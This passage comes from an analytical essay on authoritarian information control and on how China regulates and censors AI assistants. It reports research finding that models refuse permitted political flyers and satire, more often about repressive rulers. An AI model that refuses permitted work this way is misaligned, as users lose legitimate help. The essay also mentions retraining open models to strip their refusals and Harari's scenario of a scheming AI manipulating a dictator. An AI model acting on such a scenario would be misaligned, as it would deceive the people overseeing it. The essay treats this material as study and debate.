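| Above the median | 5 | 6 |

In five years, 14 of roughly 58 autocracies, about a quarter, moved towards democracy, and most of those 14 had little internet. The table does not show that the internet prevented democracy, because the countries with less internet were also poorer and differed in other ways. With about a quarter of autocracies moving towards democracy, a forecaster who picked some at random and predicted that fax machines would liberalise them would have seemed right about a few by luck within five years. The optimists' score of zero therefore partly reflects the choice of test countries.

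*Political Effects of the Internet and Social Media* (Zhuravskaya, Petrova and Enikolopov, 2020) reviews newer studies, which mostly look for effects smaller than the fall of a government, such as changes in voting, protest and attitudes. These studies do find effects, which depend on what the government does. The three reviewers contributed to this field themselves, Petrova and Enikolopov through the VK study and Zhuravskaya through the 3G study.

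A 2026 lecture by Zhuravskaya, summarised in the Royal Economic Society's *Internet and political outcomes* (2026), helps explain why mobile internet hurts governments mainly where they leave it uncensored. After the Panama Papers leak, attitudes to political corruption changed more in areas with mobile broadband than in areas of the same countries without it. The network seems to have mattered because it carried news people would otherwise have missed, and censors can block that news without shutting down the network. Zhuravskaya also reports that in the United States the electoral advantage of sitting members of Congress fell from about 11 percentage points to about three, and fell sooner where mobile broadband arrived earlier.

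The optimists had some reason to think that new media weaken people in power. But the effect is clearest where voters can replace their leaders and the state does not restrict the internet, and the forecasts were about other places.

### Sixteen years of falling scores

Freedom House's survey of online rights is consistent with the tally. According to Vesteinsson, internet freedom declined for the sixteenth year running in the year to May 2026. It worsened in 16 of the 38 countries covered, improved in eight and did not change in 14.

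The run of declines is weaker evidence than it seems, because Freedom House paused coverage of 34 of the 72 countries it had surveyed a year earlier. It chose the remaining 38 to represent different regions, regimes and types of control, not at random. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Freedom House also used to train an outside author for every country, but after the United States cut its funding, staff wrote the summaries and consulted independent experts on only some of them. There is no sign that these changes caused the latest decline, since the fuller process had found the same trend many times.

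The index also measures much more than censorship. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* divides 100 points among 21 questions, with 25 points for access, 35 for content and 40 for users' rights. The three questions that deal most directly with shutdowns, blocking and forced removal account for only 16 points. Another nine depend on infrastructure and price. Many of the remaining points concern surveillance, arrests and propaganda, which are part of state information control, but some concern cyberattacks or violence by people outside government.

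A more serious problem here is that the index hardly measures how much censored information reaches people. Only one sub-question, within a question worth four points, covers whether people use VPNs to reach blocked sources. A government that jailed hundreds of people for reading banned news would lose points even if millions kept reading it. East Germany in 1985 would have scored very badly, even though most of its people watched West German news every week.

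The index also doesn't cover the years before the internet, when many people had only state newspapers and television, so a country's score can fall for 16 years while its people remain better informed than their parents were. Some of the decline has little to do with the internet. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that freedom in general has fallen for 20 years, with media freedom and personal expression among the worst affected.

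### How quickly governments responded

If governments were getting better at controlling information, they might respond to each new medium sooner than the last. The next table shows how long each government took to introduce its first broad countermeasure after people in the country could first use the medium. VPNs are an exception, because they existed for years before many Russians wanted one.

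| Medium and country | First countermeasure | Delay | Point of control | Main cost | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave, Soviet Union | Jamming, 1948 | About a year | Carrier | More than the West spent on broadcasting | A quarter of adults listened weekly |
| West German television, East Germany | Raids on aerials, 1961 | About nine years | Device | Public anger | Nearly everything, where the signal reached |
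| Copiers, Soviet Union | Locked rooms and logbooks | None | Device | Slower office work | Small numbers of illegal copies |
| Satellite television, China | Limits on dishes, 1991 | Under a year | Device | Repeated crackdowns | Mostly entertainment, for over a decade |
| Satellite television, Iran | Ban on dishes, 1994 | About three years | Device | Repeated raids | A third of people watched weekly in 2012 |
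| Internet, China | State gateways, 1996 | About a year | Carrier | Over $6.6 billion a year by 2021 | Blocked sites, for a minority with VPNs |
| Foreign social media, China | Block on Facebook and Twitter, 2009 | About three years | Carrier | Low, because Chinese apps replaced them | A small minority of users |
| VPNs, Russia | Law telling VPNs to apply the state's blacklist, 2017 | About five years before mass use | Carrier, through companies | Disruption to businesses | Over a third of adults used one in 2025 |
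| Starlink, Iran | Complaint to the UN's radio agency, 2023 | About a year | Carrier, through diplomacy | Little; later jamming cost more | Videos of killings in January 2026 |

The delays have not clearly shortened. The Soviet Union took about a year to start jamming in the 1940s, and Iran took about a year to complain about Starlink in the 2020s. East Germany's nine years is the only long delay, and without it there is no trend. Some of the dates are debatable, and with nine cases, changing any one delay by a year or two could create or remove a pattern.

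Governments could already act fast during the Cold War. Soviet engineers jammed Radio Liberty from its first day on the air, Parta writes. The AIB, a trade association for international broadcasters, tells a story that the Soviets stopped jamming the BBC during a strike in 1985, when music replaced the usual programmes. They resumed within minutes after somebody in London played the Beatles' "Back in the USSR".

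But fast responses were not always effective. A complaint to a UN agency did not stop a Starlink terminal from working, and Russia's 2017 law did not stop tens of millions of people from using VPNs five years later. Effective controls have taken much longer. Iran needed years of work on its domestic network before its 88-day shutdown, and Russia's whitelist was still unreliable in May 2026.

The bigger change is in who pays for censorship. The Soviet state paid for its own jammers, but a modern government can pass much of the cost to internet and phone companies, or even charge people for access, as Iran did with Internet Pro. This makes the cost easier for a finance ministry to overlook, though nobody knows whether censorship has become cheaper overall.

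Governments often targeted the device itself when it was large and had few other uses. Police can spot a satellite dish or lock up a photocopier, but people also use their phones as wallets and cameras, and confiscating them would paralyse the country. That is probably why governments have moved towards controlling carriers and companies. Starlink also needs a dish, so Iranian police are searching rooftops again.

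### When control failed

Governments came closest to losing control of information in East Germany, Poland in the early 1980s, the Arab states after Al Jazeera launched, the Soviet Union from about 1987, and Iran from 2022 to 2025. Three conditions recur in these cases, although no case had all three in equal measure.

The Soviet government chose to loosen its control and stopped jamming the BBC and the Voice of America. Parta suggests that if the authorities' secret polls showed how far the audience for Western stations had fallen under glasnost, they may have decided that ending the jamming would carry little risk and gain them some credit in the West. In the short term they were wrong, because the audience climbed back towards its earlier level. East Germany's leaders also loosened control when they legalised satellite dishes.

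A crisis can also raise demand for news faster than the state can suppress it. Poland's foreign radio audience grew under martial law. Soviet listening rose modestly after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and again in 1983, when the Soviet press campaigned against the American missiles arriving in Europe. According to Parta, that campaign made people fear a war, so the government's propaganda may have led some of them to listen to Western radio.

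Divisions among the powerful weaken censorship because a censor needs people to carry out orders. During the coup of August 1991, both Gorbachev and Yeltsin relied on Radio Liberty for news from around the country, according to the Hoover Institution. The Soviet state had jammed the station for 35 years. In the Arab world the divisions were between states, and Qatar funded Al Jazeera even though its neighbours wanted it closed.

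State control can survive these conditions. Iran had a severe crisis in January 2026, and its president and judiciary openly disagreed over the shutdown that spring, yet the state kept most people offline for months. In China, demand for foreign news surged in early 2020, but the extra audience was tiny. Starting from cases where control failed makes these conditions look more powerful than they are, because nobody has counted the crises and disputes that left censorship intact.

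Whether a government succeeds in restricting a medium may depend less on how many years it waits than on how many people would miss the medium by the time it acts. The governments that failed, in East Germany, the Arab states and Iran, tried to take away a medium that people already used for everyday entertainment in their own language. East Germans, for example, had been watching Western films and football for years before the raids on aerials. China, which succeeded, blocked foreign social media before most of its people were online.

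## How governments control AI assistants

A filter can block a newspaper article without changing its text. An AI assistant writes a new answer to every question, so a government with power over the company behind the assistant can influence what the answer says as well as whether people can read it.

### From question to answer

Suppose the student in Guangzhou asks an assistant who Liu Xiaobo was. Liu won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in a Chinese prison and died in custody in 2017.

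The student first needs an assistant that works in China. The government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and it must approve Chinese assistants before they launch to the public, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

The language model behind a Chinese assistant learned by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Censors had already deleted much of what people in China wrote about Liu, so the collection probably contains little of it.

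Developers then train the model further on examples of the answers they want. If the examples include many questions about dissidents, each paired with a polite refusal, the model also learns to refuse similar questions that were not in the examples.

A separate filter checks both the question and the answer. Assistants display an answer as they write it, so users may have read half of it before the filter finds anything objectionable. In January 2025, users of the app from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, saw it begin to answer questions about the Tiananmen killings, then delete the text and apologise. Ernie Bot, from the search company Baidu, responds to some questions by suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappears from the user's history.

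Filters miss some banned speech and block some harmless speech. Chinese social media users get past them with puns and coded phrases. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) explains that AI has not solved this problem because the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training a filter. Social media companies therefore still need people to review doubtful posts. An assistant has to reply within seconds, which leaves no time for human review, and a cautious company will tend to block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

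The company can also keep a log of what the student asked. Because Chinese phone companies register their customers' real names, the police could use that log to find out who asked about Liu. A shortwave radio kept no record of what its owner listened to, and a list of visited web pages reveals less about a reader than questions in the reader's own words.

### China's rules since 2023

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal tools. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security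 assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator. The regulator counted 238 services that completed the process in 2024, according to Pan and Xu.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024), from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, sets the refusal rates a company's model has to meet. The company must collect at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering 17 kinds of banned content such as separatism, and at least 500 that it should answer. It then tests the model on a sample of at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

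The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every political question, so the company has to teach it acceptable answers.

In another test, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Many of these risks, such as sex discrimination and copyright infringement, have little to do with politics.

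Under these thresholds, a model can pass after answering 15 of 300 forbidden questions. But the 90% test measures the model's output before any filtering, and the filter should catch some of those answers. If a model refused 95% of forbidden questions and a filter caught four-fifths of the answers it did give, users would receive answers to only 1% of the questions.

The government delegates censorship to the company. The company can do the testing itself, but at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, must then sign the report. It also has to keep a list of banned keywords. TC260 recommends listing at least 10,000 and updating the list at least once a week, so names in the news can be banned quickly.

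The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China later issued a national standard with the same title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

| Subject | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | At least 95% and at most 5% | Same figures, now in a reference appendix |
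| Answers free of listed risks | At least 90% | Same |
| Sources of training text | No source with over 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content | Same |
| Text that the state blocks online | Not allowed in training | No separate ban, but companies must filter all training data |
| Users who keep entering banned content | Action such as suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | Company sets and announces its own limit |
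| Assistants that run on a user's device | No specific rule | Keyword checks, regular updates and safety logs |

The last row, which covers assistants built into phones, is the biggest extension. These assistants can work offline, so a filter on the company's computers would miss their answers. The standard requires the phone itself to check the answers and keep a log, which it can upload when it reconnects.

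This is formally a recommended standard, but its stated uses include registering services. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, thinks it is unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they change their models.

The regulator does enforce some of the rules. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it got BaiChuan to stop using questionable data sources and other companies to block political and pornographic content more effectively. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to promoting AI and supervising its risks.

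### Censorship by order

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five foreign models, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

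When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The results for accuracy are less clear-cut. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the foreign ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The student in Guangzhou can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing, but a student who had never heard of Liu might believe this description.

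A Chinese model might refuse a question because its developers trained it to, or because it learned from censored text. Pan and Xu tried to separate these causes by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text were the whole explanation, most of the gap between Chinese and foreign models should have disappeared in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models.

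Lack of ability can't explain most of the Chinese models' refusals, because they came much closer to the foreign models on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least often, was the only one of the four released before the 2023 measures took effect. That alone is weak evidence that the measures increased refusals, since ChatGLM was developed at a university and its developers may have had different aims.

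Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. But official rules require a 95% refusal rate on forbidden questions, and Chinese models refuse such questions far more often than foreign models do, so compliance with the rules is by far the most likely explanation. The distinction between government orders and bias absorbed from training text is also less clear in China than the test suggests, because the government orders companies to filter that text too.

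### Bias absorbed from state media

American companies don't have to follow China's rules on training text, but they train their models on some text that the Chinese state produced. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this text from newspapers to the models' answers. Margaret Roberts, who sorted censorship into fear, friction and flooding, co-wrote the paper.

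The researchers collected about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They then searched for matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of training text with about 189 million Chinese documents. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with the state's articles. Among documents that mentioned leading politicians or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the matching documents.

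Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what text they train their models on, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

Researchers tested the effect of such text on Llama 2, a model whose files Meta had published. After further training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the time the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did. The original said in Chinese that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China was a democracy. Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a smaller effect, so the scripting itself contributed. The effect may be smaller in a large commercial model, because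 Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before and a commercial model would encounter the same articles among far more other text.

The commercial models did show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. When the question was about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For other subjects the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

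The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Russia was excluded because too many Russian speakers live elsewhere. The researchers also asked models about Russia and North Korea in Chinese and English, and an AI judge rated the Chinese answers more favourable in 54% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

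The comparison between languages can't rule out the possibility that people who write in Chinese praise China's government for their own reasons. The case depends on all the studies together, especially the experiment, which changed the text and measured the result. Waight and colleagues later repeated three of the studies with newer models and found broadly the same pattern. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, which used a program to recognise sanitised Chinese text, also found signs of censorship in every model it tested.

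An American assistant may therefore give the student in Guangzhou a rosier picture in Chinese than in English, even if it answers every question.

### Refusing to criticise certain rulers

American models also refuse some political requests, and they refuse more often when the request is about a ruler who punishes critics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States).

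On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second. The board sent all its requests in English from Australia, where none of those laws applied.

The averages hide large differences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% about the others, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 30% and 0%. Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused nothing. (The report's text and its table on Taiwan disagree about the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, apparently because somebody swapped labels, so those figures are best left alone.)

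Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, Thailand's king or the Saudi crown prince, sometimes on the grounds that it did not target political leaders. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, and the flyers against Trump and Charles contradict this one.

Fortune (2026) points out that neither this study nor the one by Waight and colleagues shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. A more likely cause of the refusals is that developers train models to avoid helping people come to harm. A flyer against Thailand's king can put a protester in prison, and some of the refusals included a warning about that danger. Training text may also contribute, and the board says it cannot tell the causes apart.

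Taiwan doesn't fit the idea that the models simply reflect repressive laws. It has strong protection for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places. Also, when asked for opinions about the governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. The study found a real difference in these models, most of which now have newer versions, but it covered only ten places and two kinds of request, which is too few to establish a general pattern.

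Democratic governments have also begun to take an interest in how AI assistants answer political questions. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy against AI companies that secretly build ideological distortions into factual answers, according to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026). Calvert calls the policy's premise speculative. The policy's effect would depend largely on who decides what counts as a distortion.

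### Companies that stay away

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their assistants in mainland China, Russia or Iran. Sanctions are part of the reason in Iran, and the companies also have legal and security concerns, but their restrictions do some of the blocking that state censors would otherwise have to do. The companies check where a visitor's connection comes from, and may ask for a phone number or payment card from a country they serve. A student who can read a banned newspaper with just a VPN may also need a foreign phone number to use one of these assistants.

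Their absence also means these governments risk less by blocking them. GreatFire's strategy of collateral freedom relied on services that Chinese businesses could not do without, and few businesses can come to depend on an assistant whose provider won't serve them.

Domestic companies replace blocked foreign ones, as Baidu did after China blocked Google. Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, passed 50 million daily users during the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026).

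Russia has assistants from Yandex, its main search company, and from Sber, a state-controlled bank. There are far fewer independent tests of what they refuse to answer than for Chinese models. Russia's whitelist could give them an advantage, because an approved assistant can keep working during a mobile internet shutdown that cuts off every foreign one.

Turkey has handled a foreign assistant differently, treating it much like any other user whose posts the authorities wanted to remove. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts on the social network X after the assistant insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The order evidently did not change the model everywhere, since eight months later Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick about Turkey that the Oversight Board requested, at least for a user in Australia.

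### Models that anyone can download

People can avoid most of these controls by using an open-weight model. Anyone with the files can run it on their own machine, where no company can refuse service, delete an answer or log the question. China's rules for assistants on phones bind the companies that supply them, but have little effect on someone who installs a model privately. People can share the files on memory sticks, much as they shared cassettes in Iran.

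The owner of the files can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Retraining takes skill, but only one person or company has to do it, because others can then download the result.

Retraining removes refusals more easily than it fills gaps in what a model knows. If a model learned almost nothing about Liu Xiaobo, teaching it to stop refusing may only lead it to make up more answers, such as that he was a Japanese scientist. Filling the gap requires training it on accurate text. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that a few thousand documents can shift a model's political slant, though a government could use the same method to shift it toward its own views.

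The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argues that these systems spread the party's ideology abroad. But they can also give people in China a capable assistant with its refusals removed, which the party presumably did not intend.

Most people could not run the best models at home. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, the numbers a model uses to calculate its answers. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 372 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has about 16 gigabytes of memory. A model with eight billion parameters needs only about four gigabytes, but it contains fewer facts and makes more mistakes.

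An offline model also contains no news from after its training. The nurse in the capital could use it to learn how observers check an election count, or to translate a foreign article that a friend had saved. To find out about last night's tally sheets, she would still need a connection or somebody who has photographs of them.

### Who uses them under censorship

Iran's internet shutdowns would have been the best test so far, but nobody seems to have measured how many people used AI assistants during them. Almost nobody could reach foreign assistants without a white SIM card, a working Starlink terminal or a working VPN.

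Someone who had downloaded a model before Iran's 88-day shutdown could have kept using it throughout. Downloading one during the shutdown would have required transferring several gigabytes over a slow and expensive VPN. Accounts of the period contain no estimate of how many people used offline models, so any claim that these models kept many Iranians informed would be a guess.

There is better evidence that people want to ask political questions. Waight and colleagues found 822 usable questions in Chinese that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the users may have been in mainland China using a VPN, but many Chinese speakers live elsewhere. When the researchers put the same questions to commercial models in both languages, the Chinese answers were again more favourable to China's leaders and institutions.

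## Predictions about AI assistants, set against the record

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal published Cameron Berg's essay "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". Berg runs Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, according to Lukianoff and Thierer. The prediction is as bold as Clinton's line about Jell-O, but Berg gave more reasons for it.

### Why Berg expects censorship to fail

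Berg argues that the Great Firewall worked because people got information through websites, search results and social media, "chokepoints" that the state could guard. An AI assistant gives the state no page to block or post to delete, because "the subversion happens inside private conversations", in the words of an excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint — Digital freedom*.

Berg also thinks that developers cannot easily remove a model's habit of open reasoning. *AI and Communism* (Anderson 2026) quotes Berg's description of a system that "has absorbed Enlightenment epistemology" while learning to imitate human thought. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about the Tiananmen killings, the student in Guangzhou can still ask how historians check an official death toll, or whether two figures in a state newspaper can both be right. A model that could not answer these questions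 would also be worse at physics and accounting.

Berg's evidence is a study in which European researchers removed the censorship from a DeepSeek model. The model then "answered freely about every topic" that Beijing had tried to suppress, according to the passage quoted in Rosen's *Our AI Race with China* (2026). Berg expects American models to be even more potent if they are ever "deployed inside China" as a personal tutor for every user.

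Berg's argument is the dictator's dilemma with a better second premise. Shultz largely assumed that a government could not have information technology and also control it. Berg offers a reason, which is that the controls damage the technology the government wants.

Some evidence suggests that censorship makes AI models worse, but the damage looks small so far. Margaret Roberts found that DeepSeek refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents or got them wrong. She also said, in an interview in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that Chinese models do extremely well on scientific questions. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that censorship cripples a model. Berg's subtler claim, that a patient user can reason around a refusal, is still unsettled because most tests of Chinese models use direct questions.

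The argument about private conversations is weaker. Neighbours can't see a chat with an assistant, but the company that runs the assistant can read, filter and log it. China also censors private conversations between people. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from their phone and never reached the colleague.

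As for the personal tutor, no leading American company offers one in mainland China.

### Amodei's helper for dissidents

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had described a similar hope in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to topple the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević. Everyone would carry one in their pocket, and dictators would be "powerless to block or censor" it. He reasoned that repressive governments survive partly by keeping people from realising how many others share their discontent, which resembles Granovetter's argument about thresholds.

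Amodei's prediction was more conditional than Clinton's or Murdoch's. He saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to inherently favour democracy, and his hope depended on democracies controlling the most powerful systems. Democracies might then offer AI services that autocracies lacked the technical ability to block. Since he said only that an AI assistant "could" help dissidents, the prediction is impossible to judge.

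Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, described a hoped-for sequence of events. Democracies would trade the benefits of AI for China's good behaviour abroad, AI would defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr made all this conditional on democracies having a monopoly on the most powerful AI. That condition looks unlikely to hold because China has several capable developers, so the rest of the sequence may never be tested.

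The unblockable channel is the hard part of both plans, as Starlink's users in Iran found.

### Machines that obey, or don't

The historian Yuval Noah Harari sees a different danger to dictators, which is that a ruler who gives AI systems too much power might become their puppet. He said in Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators* that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates. He also said that a scheming AI would have to get past courts, legislators and the press in a democracy, but would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual" in a dictatorship. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a guide to Harari's 2024 book, adds that a regime cannot frighten or punish a bot as it can a person.

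An algorithm that decided what the president heard would weaken the president, but readers such as the nurse in the capital might know no more about the tally sheets than before. Harari also thinks AI could help dictators by processing the amount of information that overwhelmed Soviet officials. He gives the example of Iran, where cameras recognise women driving without a hijab so that the state can confiscate their cars.

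Amodei makes the opposite forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel to the earlier essay. Amodei writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, but AI-enabled autocracies "would not have such limits". Drones could follow citizens around, and a powerful model reading everyone's messages could list those who disagree with the government, including people who had never said so openly. A personal AI assistant that had known someone for years could shape their opinions.

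Several collapses in the record support his premise. Iran's generals declared themselves neutral in 1979, East German guards opened the gates in 1989, and Soviet commanders refused to storm the Moscow parliament in 1991. If machines had held those posts, the governments might have lasted longer. But Iran's rulers found enough willing people to kill thousands of protesters in January 2026, so human reluctance does not reliably restrain governments even now.

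Surveillance can also create opponents by wrongly identifying people as dissidents. Truex gives the example of a population in which one person in a hundred is a dissident and the system wrongly identifies another five to ten, who then have their own grievance. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China at Stanford, had already pointed out that Chinese officials accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone. She expects a backlash only when the mistakes affect a large share of the population, as the COVID-19 lockdowns did in 2022. Roberts pointed out that more accurate AI might therefore strengthen surveillance by angering fewer people.

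In both essays, Amodei also recommends keeping advanced chips away from China. Wohlstetter's advice to distrust sweeping predictions that come with a policy prescription applies here too.

### What Roberts and Pan said to Berg

Truex asked Roberts and Pan about the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts together. Roberts had read Berg's essay and found the argument familiar, because people had said the same about social media, which activists then used to organise and governments used to repress. She said the result depended on who was using it better at the time, and she expects the same of AI.

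Her more specific objection is that the internet multiplied the places where people could get news, and assistants reverse that trend. A few companies make the best models, and "everyone seems to be going to those models". Roberts compares this with television before cable, when there were only a handful of channels, which governments could easily co-opt. China can block ChatGPT and control the models that remain. People with technical skill will find something else, but most people will use DeepSeek.

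Pan objects that AI makes information almost effortless to produce but gives people no more time to read it. She also doubts that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments will carry over to everyday life, where many sources compete. The Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news are good evidence for her view. An assistant might do better than a newspaper's website because people already use it for homework and recipes, but they still have to ask it about politics.

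Neither Pan nor Roberts thinks the matter is settled. Pan regards open-weight models as the best news for citizens, since people can retrain them to offset political restrictions. She says independent use would be very hard to imagine if every Chinese model were closed and every company complied with the government. Roberts suggests that AI could do some of the work of the civil society that China has suppressed. For example, a villager suing a local government could have an assistant search thousands of official documents for evidence, without founding an organisation that the police could close.

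### A censor short of examples

Chinese filters lack examples of dissent to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, explains that people under repression change what they say, so the data contain less of what the censor wants to find. Yang calls this shortage the "authoritarian data problem".

Suppose a platform trains a filter on posts that its human censors have deleted. In a town where nobody dares to complain about the chemical plant, those posts include hardly any complaints about it. If the plant then explodes and thousands of people describe what happened in their own words, the filter fails when the government needs it most, because its training data contained no posts like theirs.

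Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) praised Yang for testing the idea against quantitative data, where others had offered only sweeping arguments. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, warned that censors could get around the shortage of training data by using posts from countries where people speak freely. Law doubts that this would be enough, because Chinese slang and coded jokes do not resemble posts on Western platforms. Law also advises Chinese people abroad to write plainly so that censors learn less from their posts.

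How long the blind spot lasts matters more than whether it exists. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Talk of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. Newer language models probably shorten the delay further, because they often need only a written instruction to remove a topic, rather than thousands of examples. Lawfare reports that AI already helps Chinese platforms recognise coded language and catch posts before they spread. Yang's argument therefore gives good reason to expect leaks in a crisis, but much less reason to expect the state to lose control for five years.

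### Three forecasts with numbers and dates

Few people have made numerical predictions about how AI assistants would affect state information control. A Substack post from early 2023, *Forecasting Authoritarian and Sovereign Power uses of Large Language Models*, made three.

| Forecast | Probability given | Deadline | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country creates a national language model and legally requires its use for censorship or propaganda | 70% | End of 2024 | False |
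| At least three countries produce "sovereign" models | 50% | End of 2025 | True |
| One country cuts another off from its model as an economic sanction | 10% | End of 2026 | False so far |

The first forecast was right that China wanted models that followed the party line, but wrong that it would make everyone use a state model. It set rules for private companies instead. The second forecast is true if "sovereign" means built by a public institution, since the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Switzerland had all released such a model by the deadline.

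The third prediction has less than four weeks left. American sanctions were already helping to keep ChatGPT out of Iran when the post appeared, so that case does not count as a new event. Pan still spoke of such a cut-off as hypothetical in 2026.

The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, is the average squared gap between each probability and the result, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. If the third forecast stays false, the squared gaps are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.01, for an average of 0.25. Answering 50% to all three questions would have earned the same score. If China's rules were enough to make the first forecast true, the score would improve to about 0.12. Three forecasts are too few to say much about the forecaster, but the largest error came from expecting the state to own the machine, as Goebbels had sponsored a cheap radio for German homes, and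 overlooking delegated censorship.

### From the tally to the next ten years

If each medium in each country counts as one case, applying Laplace's rule to the tally of earlier media gives a starting estimate of a 70% chance of success for reach, 12.5% for control and 8% for a change of regime.

For reach, both failures were in China, and all six cases elsewhere succeeded. Applying the rule to each group separately, instead of using that average, gives 25% for China and 88% for other countries.

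Some features of AI should raise these estimates. An open-weight model can still work during an internet shutdown, although it lacks information about recent events. An assistant can also translate a foreign article and explain how to install a VPN, which would help people who stay behind the firewall because they lack English or technical skills. These features help people who already want censored information, or who would want it if it were easier to get, so they should raise the chance of reaching a tenth of adults more than the chance of reaching most adults.

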